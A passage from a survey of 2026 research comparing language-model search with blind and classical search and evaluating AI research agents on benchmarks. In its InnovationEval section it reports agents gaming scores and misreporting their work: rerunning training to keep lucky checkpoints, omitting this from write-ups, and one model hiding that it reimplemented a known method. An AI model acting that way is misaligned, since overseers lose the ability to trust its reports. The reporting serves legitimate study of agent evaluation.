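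A follow-up by Anthropic had more success. Agents looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, and their best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Anthropic didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive further training. The ideas were again mostly familiar, and 98% of the proposed methods for reducing flattery used the same published technique.

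### Comparison with AutoML-Zero and Lion

The table sets these systems beside the two main examples of blind search. The speedrun figures are from the first experiment.

| System | Limits set by people | Source of proposals | Candidates tested | Evaluator | Main gain | Larger scale or production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | Three-part programs, 65 operations | Random mutation | Up to 10,000 a second per core | Accuracy on tiny image tasks | 84.1% accuracy against 82.2% for a small network | Gain held on full-size images |
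| Lion | Optimizers built from 45 functions, starting with AdamW | Random mutation | 20,000 to 30,000 in one search | Small training runs of up to 20 minutes | As little as a fifth of the computing on one image dataset | In use at Google, but no clear speed advantage on language models |
| FunSearch | One function in a fixed program | Language model | 140 runs, 4 successful | Size of a valid cap set | 512 points against 496 | Not applicable |
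| AlphaEvolve | Starting program and goal | Language models | No count published in the announcements | Automatic scoring of each program | 0.7% of Google's computing, 1% of Gemini's training time | In production |
| ASI-ARCH | Linear attention | Language models with research notes | 1,773 | Small training runs and a language model's rating | 0.97 points over DeltaNet | Smaller gain on new tests, slower training |
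| Autoresearch | One training file | Coding agent | About 700, 20 kept | Loss of a small model | 11% less training time | Gain held at twice the depth |
| Speedrun agents | Optimizer and related settings | Two coding agents | About 10,000 runs | Steps to a fixed loss | 2,930 steps against 2,990 | Not tested |
| AIDE² | Code around a fixed language model | Research agent | 99, 7 accepted | Hidden scores on research tasks | Grade up from 0.703 to 0.778 | Gain held on four new benchmarks |
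| Weak-to-strong agents | Models, data and direction of research | Nine research agents | No count published | PGR | 0.97 against 0.23 | Mixed on new data, no clear gain in production |

The clearest change is that proposals no longer have to come from a list of permitted operations. Hit rates also look far higher than in blind search, with autoresearch keeping one change in 35 and AIDE² one in 14. But the newer systems had the advantage of starting from good code, and each defined success differently. Isolating the language model's contribution requires tests that give different search methods the same task and budget.

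Some of the newer systems also ran larger tests. ASI-ARCH's first stage took about 10,000 GPU-hours for 1,773 designs, or five to six GPU-hours each, far more than a candidate got in the search that found Lion. These tests are still tiny compared with training a frontier model. AlphaEvolve's tests could measure the goal more directly, but the other systems still depended on small experiments to predict larger ones, with uneven results.

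People also chose the score for every search in advance. ASI-ARCH's score was the furthest from a simple metric because it included a language model's ratings of each design's novelty and elegance, but Xu and colleagues decided what the model would rate and how much its ratings counted. Anthropic says that it chose the weak-to-strong problem because it has a single objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems are much less tidy.

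Choosing the score can be a large part of the research. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that the experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions. A count of candidates tested leaves out this work, and the agents in the table did very little of it.

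## Language models against blind and classical search on equal budgets

Developers of language-model search systems rarely check whether a simpler method would do as well. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 systems that rewrite code or settings for recommendation and ranking. None of the 27 was compared with a random search on an equal budget.

In 2026 several groups tested how much the language model and the evolutionary loop around it each contribute. Some tests replaced the model with random mutation or a classical method, and others kept the model but removed the loop.

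### Tuning fourteen settings

Ferreira and colleagues compared nine methods on Karpathy's autoresearch task, in which each training run lasts five minutes. They gave each method 24 hours of GPU time and repeated every search with three random seeds. The score is bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Every method started from Karpathy's settings, which score about 0.991.

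Most of the methods could change only 14 settings, such as the number of layers, the batch size and several learning rates. Ferreira and colleagues extracted this list from the training script automatically, but chose the range of each setting themselves. One agent could rewrite the whole script. The main experiments used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and later experiments used stronger models.

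| Method | Could change | Bits per byte | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur (CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6) | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17% |
| Centaur (CMA-ES with Qwen) | 14 settings | 0.9763 | 15% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | Training script | 0.9770 | 5% |
| SMAC, a classical method | 14 settings | 0.9778 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 16% |
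| Code-editing agent, Qwen | Training script | 0.9814 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, original design, Qwen | 14 settings | 0.9862 | 48% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, public software version, Qwen | 14 settings | 0.9882 | 61% |
| Agent without code access, Qwen | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |

Random search improved on the starting settings about a quarter as much as TPE did. The language-model methods that could change only the 14 settings did no better overall than random search. One of these methods, LLAMBO, uses a language model to predict how well untried settings will perform.

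Ferreira and colleagues attribute much of the difference to memory. A training run crashes if its configuration needs more memory than the GPU allows, and LLAMBO's runs crashed about as often as random search's, even though it had the record of every earlier failure. TPE and CMA-ES learned which regions to avoid. But crashes can't be the whole explanation, because each took under 30 seconds, and random search still completed about 250 training runs, compared with about 280 for TPE. The agent without code access also finished last despite almost never crashing, because it settled early on a small region and stayed there. A high crash rate is probably a symptom of a search that isn't learning from its results.

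Access to the code made language models much more competitive. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even Opus 4.6 fell short of the best classical methods. But it trailed TPE by only 0.0002, and each method's scores varied by about ten times that between seeds, so the result is better read as a tie. Classical methods found configurations as good as the Qwen agent's in about a quarter of the time, which supports the Hacker News commenter who predicted that ordinary tuning software would have been faster.

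The best result came from Centaur, a hybrid that Ferreira and colleagues designed. CMA-ES proposes a configuration for every trial. On about 30% of trials, a language model receives that proposal, CMA-ES's current picture of the search space, the five best configurations and the last 20 results. It can replace the proposal, and nearly always does. CMA-ES learns from the outcome either way. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61 and long-range attention in every layer. The language model changed the batch size to 64, which suits the hardware better, and chose short-range attention, which needs less memory. The trial set a new best score for that run.

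It is less clear that such knowledge explains Centaur's lead. In the run that Ferreira and colleagues examined in detail, the language model made 32% of the proposals but only 25% of the improvements. A model with only 0.8 billion parameters, making a tenth of the proposals, reached 0.9744, almost as good as Opus 4.6, though on only two seeds. When Qwen made 80% of the proposals, the result was worse than CMA-ES alone. Some of the benefit might come from any interruption that stops CMA-ES from settling in a poor region, which it sometimes did when run alone, with scores ranging from 0.9741 to 0.9829. The experiment did not test this by adding occasional random jumps to CMA-ES.

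The budget excluded the language models' response time, which favoured them, but they could not search for papers or look up documentation. The experiment also covered only one task.

*When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about models trained on tables of data. The language model's early lead over classical search came from the default configuration it began with. Classical search that began with the same default caught up within a few trials and then overtook it. The language model's own suggestions added at most 0.4 percentage points to the score that guided the search, and nothing measurable on fresh data.

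Language models may do better when settings can change during a run. *LLMZero* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts reinforcement learning settings while a language model trains. With comparable GPU time, it beat random and grid search on all four tasks. On one task, a practitioner's settings left the model at 53.2%, slightly worse than before training, while with LLMZero it reached 58.5%. But random and grid search had to keep settings fixed throughout each run, so the comparison can't show how much of the advantage came from the agent's language model and how much from changing settings partway through.

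### Sampling programs without evolving them

Tuning software can't write programs, so tests on programs usually keep the language model and vary the search method. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simple methods. Plain sampling generates many programs independently with the model and keeps the best one. Sequential sampling generates a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran without errors, and generates another batch. Neither method uses scores to decide which programs to build on.

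All three methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts on nine mathematical problems, such as packing circles into a square, with a budget of $20 per method per problem. Plain sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems and tied it on two, while sequential sampling beat it on four and tied it on two. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so any single win or loss is weak evidence, but the expected advantage for evolution did not appear.

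Two other tests used different kinds of budget. When each method could write 50 programs per problem, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten hard optimization problems. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for machine learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions with a 24-hour limit. Plain sampling matched or beat AIDE in only two, so seeing earlier programs seems to help with some tasks.

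A language model's training makes it far more likely to write sensible programs than nonsense, which helps plain sampling much as a search space full of good architectures helped random search in architecture search. Since removing the evolutionary components changed the results so little, most of the performance came from the model and the way people had set up each problem, which all three methods shared.

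One of the nine problems, finding how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, is a possible exception. AlphaEvolve reached 593, both simple methods reached 438, and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so we can't tell from these figures whether its search method explains its higher result.

Newer models have not clearly changed these results, although the answer depends on how one counts the budget. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 600 runs covering three evolutionary methods and five tasks. Researchers usually let each method propose the same number of programs, but evolutionary prompts tend to be long, so evolution got about six times as many tokens as independent sampling. After Oved and colleagues equalized the tokens and removed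 programs that exploited flaws in the scoring, evolution's lead over independent sampling shrank to 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. It remained at 23 to 28% in the other three, all on the same task. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the same split, but results from another model showed that the size of the lead also depends on the model.

The best method can also depend on the length of the search, so a comparison at one budget can be misleading. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), the same group found one task on which the method that looked worst from a single starting point was the best from forty.

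Evolution outperformed prompting alone in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), where Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals. Evolution kept finding better programs, while prompting alone improved little after the first few proposals. The methods probably didn't use equal numbers of tokens, but prompting alone had nearly levelled off, so more proposals might not have closed the gap.

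Repetition may be one reason evolution often adds so little. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) traced every edit made by four evolutionary systems on 16 tasks. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted.

### Changing the problem

The most striking improvement in the work of Gideoni and colleagues came from restating a problem, which none of the search methods could do. The problem, one of nine, asks for the lowest possible bound in a mathematical inequality. The earlier bound was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods lowered it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that it was easier to optimize and covered a larger class of functions. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, so the new formulation brought a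 gain more than ten times as large as search had on the original.

Smaller changes to the set-up also mattered. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert hints, such as that the best arrangement probably mixes circles of different sizes. The system found its best known result in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three without them. Anyone who compared two systems using each one's own prompt could easily credit the search method with gains that came from the hints.

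How a search tests its candidates can also matter more than the search method. Gideoni and colleagues had several methods design sequences of model calls for answering competition mathematics questions. The winning designs lost more than ten percentage points on new questions, and all did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. The new questions were probably harder, which would explain part of the drop, but the simple vote lost only about five points. The rest looks like the winner's curse, where a design wins partly because it got lucky in testing. After Gideoni and colleagues retested promising designs more thoroughly, plain sampling found a design about as good as a vote over ten answers.

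These results suggest that one cause of blind search's disappointing record can also affect language models. Even when a model can write any program, the way people state the problem can limit its search as much as AutoML-Zero's list of operations did. A research agent might learn to restate problems for itself, but it would also need to show that a solution to the restated problem still answers the original question.

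### When random mutation scored higher

Few studies have compared random mutation with a language model on the same programs. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for quantum error-correcting codes. Such a code protects the information in k logical qubits by spreading it over n physical qubits. Its distance d is the smallest number of physical errors that can corrupt the information undetected. A good code has a high k and d. A code with a distance of 2 can't correct even one error.

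The search worked on Python programs that generate codes for grids of different sizes, starting from about 300 lines that people had written. To compare methods, Cruz-Benito and colleagues added up the highest k on each of eight grids. Random search scored 299 with 80,000 evaluations. The language model scored 704 with about 213,000 evaluations, though a later campaign reached the same total with about 50,000. A genetic algorithm that made random edits to the same kind of program averaged 1,037 with 14,000 evaluations.

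Blind variation easily won on this score. But the score doesn't account for distance, and the genetic algorithm's best codes all had a distance of 2 or less, which makes them useless for correcting errors. The language model's search also produced codes with a distance of 12.

The methods had different information, so this result doesn't show that the language model is better. Only the language model's search received estimates of distance, so nothing steered the genetic algorithm away from useless codes. The estimates were also poor, sometimes 12 times too high, and the language model's search had at first drifted towards distance-2 codes as well. A simpler genetic algorithm, which changed the numbers defining each code, found codes with distances of 4 to 6 on two grids where the language model's programs failed. Cruz-Benito and colleagues caution against strong conclusions.

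One of the language model's edits shows both the value and the danger of informed proposals. The code with the highest k had an unusually simple structure, so the model added a strategy for generating more codes like it. This raised the program's score by 40%. Random edits to numbers and blocks of code could hardly have produced such a strategy. But the model's inference, though sensible, was based on misleading measurements, and exact calculations later showed that every code of this type had a distance of only 2 or 4.

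The study is good evidence that random mutation can still compete when each test takes little compute and small edits usually leave a working program. Machine learning experiments rarely take so little compute. A fairer comparison would give both methods exact distances and the same number of tests.

### Adding hypotheses to the loop

People who distinguish research agents from evolutionary search often point out that an agent can form a hypothesis and learn from its failure. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, tried to build this into a system. An agent had to write down a hypothesis and predict the score before each change, then explain any difference between the predicted and actual scores. When progress stalled, another agent suggested a new way of looking at the problem.

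The task was to write a program that finds the short DNA patterns to which particular proteins bind. On 132 datasets, the agent's program scored 0.842 at telling real binding regions from shuffled DNA, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. STREME, a standard tool, scored 0.803 and took 11 times as long.

Smith then tested whether the scientific method was responsible for the agent's results, using a plan registered in advance. He ran ten versions of the agent, most with part of the procedure removed, ten times each for 15 rounds per run. All used the language model GLM-4.7. For comparison, Smith collected independent programs from the same model and calculated the expected score of the best of 15.

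The best of 15 independent programs would score about 0.846 on the measure that guided the search. The agent with the full scientific procedure averaged 0.794 and used seven to eight times as many tokens. Seven of the ten agent versions failed to beat independent sampling. The version that clearly did best, scoring 0.890, received only the problem, the scoring interface, a baseline and its own last attempt. The agents didn't seem to learn much from making predictions. Depending on the version, the actual score fell within the predicted range only 32 to 61% of the time, and that rate did not improve during a run.

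Even the winner's lead disappeared on 53 held-out datasets with real genomic DNA. Its best program scored 0.874, against 0.877 for the full procedure and 0.876 for independent sampling. Three evolutionary systems, including ShinkaEvolve, scored roughly 0.85 to 0.86, and a modified version of one reached 0.882. These small differences mean little, because each figure is the highest held-out score among many programs. In one run, the held-out score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 while the score visible to the agent kept improving, much as Lion's search had overfitted its small test tasks.

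The enforced procedure therefore added nothing measurable over evolution or independent sampling. Smith concludes that automated research amounts to sampling, selecting and remixing what a model already knows. That goes well beyond what the experiment supports, because it tested one model on one task and had too few runs to detect most differences between versions. The agent with the short prompt could also still form its own hypotheses, so the experiment is better evidence against making a model fill in a worksheet than against reasoning about experiments.

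Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) had more success with explicit ideas in *SEAEVO*. Their software labels each program with a short description of its strategy, groups similar strategies, and regularly asks a language model which groups are still improving and which have stalled. On four problems in computer systems, it raised ShinkaEvolve's average score by 32%. About half of that gain came from one exceptional run out of three on a single problem. On a problem with a narrow range of possible strategies, the gain was only 3%.

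Luo and colleagues also tested the parts of their system separately on a circle-packing problem. Having the model describe a strategy before writing code barely changed the average score, from 2.502 to 2.504, which is consistent with Smith's finding that stating a hypothesis does little by itself. Regular review of strategies raised the score to 2.563, and all the parts together raised it to 2.630. But the full system cost about 30% more per run than the original, and Luo and colleagues compared it only with other evolutionary systems, so plain sampling with the same money might have done as well.

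### Where the advantage survives

CMA-ES in Centaur and the strategy review in SEAEVO both accumulate information over the whole search, and both additions helped. This suggests that language models contribute mainly through their prior knowledge and are less reliable at drawing lessons from a long series of trials.

Initial knowledge helps little when searching a fixed list of numerical settings, because a good default supplies much of it and classical methods soon learn the rest. It helps more when the candidates are programs. Opus 4.6 with access to the code clearly beat random search on the same GPU budget, although random search could change only the 14 settings. The evidence for more open-ended programs is indirect, because most of these studies had no version with random mutation and the quantum-code study gave its methods unequal feedback. Still, $20 of plain sampling from a language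 model matched or improved on some of AlphaEvolve's results, whereas random programs in AutoML-Zero almost never solved even trivial tasks. The choice of problems alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

On equal budgets, language models therefore still have an advantage over blind search because they propose much better candidate programs. These studies give much less support to the idea that the models also search more intelligently once they start getting results.

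That second conclusion could soon be out of date. Opus 4.6 was the strongest language model in the tuning comparison, and the later speedrun agents ran on newer models. The best of those agents did learn from their own trials, but they also had far more freedom to choose experiments than a model that only supplies the next program in a fixed loop.

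## Tests of agents on open-ended AI research

A contest with a fixed score tests only part of an agent's skill at choosing experiments. A researcher also has to decide which ideas are worth testing, what evidence would settle a question and when to abandon an approach. In 2026 several groups left more of these decisions to agents, and the results seem to conflict. Agents fell far short of human researchers at inventing a training method or writing a research paper, but the best model was more efficient than human experts at choosing experiments to raise a known score.

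### Reinventing a method from an unseen paper

The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could match an invention that was too recent for them to know. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes this test, InnovationEval. The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. SDPO is used in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on large amounts of text. The agents had to develop a new post-training technique to beat a strong existing baseline, and Owen and Bye compared the agents' gains with SDPO's. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) had already built tasks in a similar way from five published papers, keeping each paper's data and baselines but withholding its method.

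GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but Sol seems to have copied earlier methods, and its technique made training much slower. The part of Sol's method that the task allowed achieved 15% of SDPO's gain at similar training times.

Both agents also made their results look better than they were. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest result. Averaging repeated runs is good practice, but keeping only the best overstates how well a method works (the winner's curse) and can make a useless method look like a modest improvement.

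The transcripts show that both models recognized this and went ahead. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length, though these did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, or gaming the score, but can't tell how much was intentional cheating and how much was confusion.

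By the time Epoch finished the write-up, newer models had been released, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO. Its account of the work did not mention SDPO, though it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several experiments with negative results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

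If agents lacked only good ideas, giving them the idea should have closed most of the gap. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is also still a bottleneck. That seems right, but published results are often hard to reproduce, so the fair comparison would be with a human engineer given the same text and GPU time.

InnovationEval also sets a high bar, because Epoch chose a paper whose method worked, while many human research projects produce nothing useful. An agent that falls short of that paper may still be as good as a typical researcher, but the result does show that agents can't yet reliably produce a comparable invention with 3,000 GPU-hours.

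### Working without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a research question and let them decide what would answer it, whereas InnovationEval gave its agents a metric to improve. The questions came from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The researchers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

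Ordinary peer review is an unreliable test of AI research agents. In 2025, one of three papers by an automated system, AI Scientist-v2, scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop. But papers are cheap to generate, so a developer can submit many and report only those that get in. Peer review is also erratic. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. An unpublished paper makes a better test because researchers have already spent months on its question and an agent can't look up their answer.

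One of the papers was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model for data in tables. For each, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls, further credits for GPUs and full access to the web. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 overall and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They were less harsh about originality, giving the personas paper 3 out of 4. They mainly complained that the agents had chosen data and experiments without good reasons and drawn conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence.

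Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures in the logs:

1. The agents misjudged the standard for publishable research. They proposed ideas much like the authors' own, then rejected them after tests on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, and presented these weak negative results as findings.
2. They responded unimaginatively to criticism. In dozens of rounds of review, the AI reviewers they consulted never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents mostly added caveats.
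3. They failed to back out of dead ends. Both dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards.
4. They managed resources badly. Both spent less than half of the money for model calls and stopped with hours to spare, although their papers had not met their own standard.
5. They drifted away from their instructions, including rules on how long to explore and how long the paper could be. Both papers broke the conference's technical requirements.

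Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Such bias can't explain the unspent budget or the excessive length, and the AI reviewers, who had no competing paper, didn't recommend acceptance either. The choice of model and software could also matter, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and found nearly all the same failures.

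Some of these weaknesses also appeared in earlier models. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, 2026) reported impatience, poor resource management and too much reliance on template-based reasoning in agents built on models such as Claude 4 and GPT-5. The first two evidently persisted in Opus 4.8 despite its better general ability.

Epoch found a similar weakness in newer models when it tested them on its own work. Staff graded AI output on tasks they do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, by the standard they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round, with 65% of the required items. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.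 A competent researcher might also set the limit too low, but would probably check the set-up before reporting the failures as a finding.

Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard in the November round, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch's index of general capabilities. The October leaders scored 65%, but an AI could not necessarily take over 65% of the work, because a person would still have to find and fix what is wrong with the rest. Both rounds also come from a single organization judging its own kind of work.

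Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a broader benchmark of 25 machine learning research challenges, in which agents have 12 hours to develop their own experiments and metrics. All five models tested fell below the target.

### Choosing experiments to raise a known score

The most favourable result for agents comes from a narrower test. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured what they call experimental research taste, the ability to design experiments and interpret their results once someone else has chosen the problem. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Human experts used the same coding agent, so programming skill gave neither side an advantage.

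The eight tasks include selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with relevant experience, assigned at least two to each task and took the best attempt as the baseline. They then compared models with it using a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's compute to reach a score / model's compute to reach the same score.

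Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower final score. If the expert finishes after 40 hours and the model passes the expert's final score after 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. If anything, the comparison favours the experts, because it uses their best attempt on each task but the model's average over several runs. Opus 5.5 cost $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

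Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, measured since 2023. The two rates can differ this much because progress within a run slows down. Suppose every doubling of compute adds 0.1 to an expert's score, which ends at 1.0 after 40 hours. A model that stays 0.1 ahead reaches 1.0 after 20 hours, so its compute multiplier is 2, but its final score is only 10% higher. At the measured rates, three months of progress doubles the multiplier and raises final scores by about 15%.

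Which measure matters more depends on the purpose. A laboratory short of chips would value getting the same result in half the time, but the final scores are more relevant to whether an agent can find something that experts couldn't.

Besides making better first guesses, newer models keep finding improvements for longer. Older models such as o1 typically found one working solution and then tuned its settings. After 30 hours of computing, 21% of runs with GPT-5 were still improving, compared with 43% of runs with Fable 5.1. In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the description and earlier results. The models have now closed about half the gap between a naive guess that the score will stay the same and the limit set by random variation. An agent that can predict an experiment's outcome can save compute by not running it, which random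 mutation has no way to do.

Agents were weaker at judging noise. The people who made the strongest human attempts began by measuring how much repeated runs varied, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. The speedrun agents judged noise much better, perhaps partly because Prime Intellect had given them an estimate of the variation in advance.

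### Tuning, recombining and inventing

A high score doesn't show what kind of research an agent did, because careful tuning can also raise scores. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents changed how a model learns or only how its training is run. Agents had four hours on one GPU to improve each of ten research codebases, each with a different kind of training or model-editing algorithm. They could use a quick proxy test as often as they liked. Chi and colleagues then ran the submitted code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model on a metric the agents couldn't query.

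On their scale, 0 is a model with no useful information, 0.1 is the codebase's original algorithm and 1 is a perfect result. One task is to remove weights from a language model while keeping its perplexity low. The original algorithm gives a perplexity of 53.4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Cutting perplexity to 16.2 closes 30% of that gap on a logarithmic scale, so the score is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30, or 0.37.

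The average score over 290 attempts was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. These scores look worse than they are, because nobody can predict ordinary text perfectly, and Chi and colleagues didn't measure what a human expert would score. The original algorithms are a more useful comparison. In 124 attempts, the agent scored below 0.1, which it could roughly have matched by leaving the original algorithm unchanged. Many of these agents had probably trusted a misleading quick test or submitted code that failed when run for longer.

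Agents often only tune the existing method, even when they are allowed to change everything. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 left the learning procedure alone and adjusted things like training budgets and hyperparameters, averaging 0.126. The other 122 changed the objective, the update rule, the training signal or the data, and averaged 0.226. Settings that made models reason for longer raised the share of these deeper changes from 8% to 64%, and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196. The deeper changes may not have caused the higher scores, because an agent that reasons for longer may also write better code and test it more carefully.

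Jaffe and Sherburn looked for invention more directly, using a language model to classify 540 submissions by how much they departed from published work. Low-scoring runs mostly used standard recipes with adjusted settings. Higher-scoring runs more often combined several published techniques or altered one of them. No submission contained a structural component new to the literature, nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs.

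The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined published parts and 8% modified one. The agents' lack of invention in TasteVal is therefore weak evidence of a gap between agents and people. Recombining known techniques may be the sensible choice with only forty hours on one chip.

### Why the results are compatible

The tests differ in how much of the research people had done before the agent started.

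| Test | What people supplied | What the agent had to decide | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Problem, score and a coding agent | Which experiments to run and what to conclude | 20 models, up to Opus 5.5 | Best model 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts |
| AI4AI-Bench | Working code and a quick proxy test | What to change in the algorithm | Six systems, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Average of 0.166, where the original code scores 0.1 |
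| InnovationEval | General goal, metric and baseline | Which new method to develop and how to test it | GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, then newer models | 15% of the human method's gain |
| Shadow evaluations | Research question | Hypotheses, data, tests and what counts as an answer | Opus 4.8, with a check on GPT-5.6 Sol | Both papers rejected |
| Epoch's work tasks, November | Assignment and context | Varies by task | Six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | None met the employee standard |

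Differences between models explain only part of the conflict. Opus 4.8, which wrote both rejected papers, had a compute multiplier of 0.84 in TasteVal, not clearly below the best human attempts. Fable 5.1 reached about 1.7 in TasteVal but gave up on SDPO in InnovationEval, even though it probably knew the method. The same model can perform like an expert on one task and poorly on another, depending on which parts of the research the task leaves to it.

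Jaffe and Sherburn tested one of these differences by withholding the score on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Withholding the score seems to have roughly halved the agents' efficiency, though neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts used for comparison had seen the score. Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, which often predicted the hidden score poorly. Agents can thus already try to design a good proxy, and the newer model chose its data more sensibly.

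TasteVal also does not test the choice of problem. Anthropic's benchmark, *TASTE*, tests part of that skill. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and experienced researchers' preferences between them, which other researchers share about 77% of the time. In a forum discussion, a commenter questioned the conclusion that models do worse than people, because the human judges had discussed and revised their ratings and the models had no such opportunity. Before the discussion, the humans agreed no more often than chance would predict. If experienced researchers agree so little at first, it will be hard to show that an agent has better or worse judgment about which problems matter.

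The tests also define success differently. TasteVal scores a model higher the sooner it reaches an expert's result, while InnovationEval compares the model's result with a method good enough to publish. An agent can reach ordinary solutions twice as fast without finding an unusual one.

Results of this kind also go out of date quickly. The shadow evaluations appeared in August and used Opus 4.8, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat them with stronger models. If agents' efficiency doubles every three months, a failure by a model from early 2026 is weak evidence of what agents will do in 2027. Jaffe and Sherburn found no sign that progress was slower without a visible score, since the older and newer models lost a similar proportion of their efficiency when it was hidden. But they compared only two models, and no comparable trend exists yet for writing a sound paper.

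Some forecasts are very sensitive to this trend. Jaffe and Sherburn put their figures into the AI Futures Model, which estimates how AI research might speed itself up. The probability that better research taste alone would lead to runaway acceleration rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as fast in frontier research, which uses huge clusters of chips, as in small tasks with quick, reliable scores.

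### Old failures and new ones

Several of the agents' failures resembled those of blind search. Agents mistook lucky runs for progress, stayed close to existing recipes, and chose changes that did badly in longer runs. Sol's technique lost more than half of its apparent gain in a fairer comparison, as Lion and VeLO lost much of theirs.

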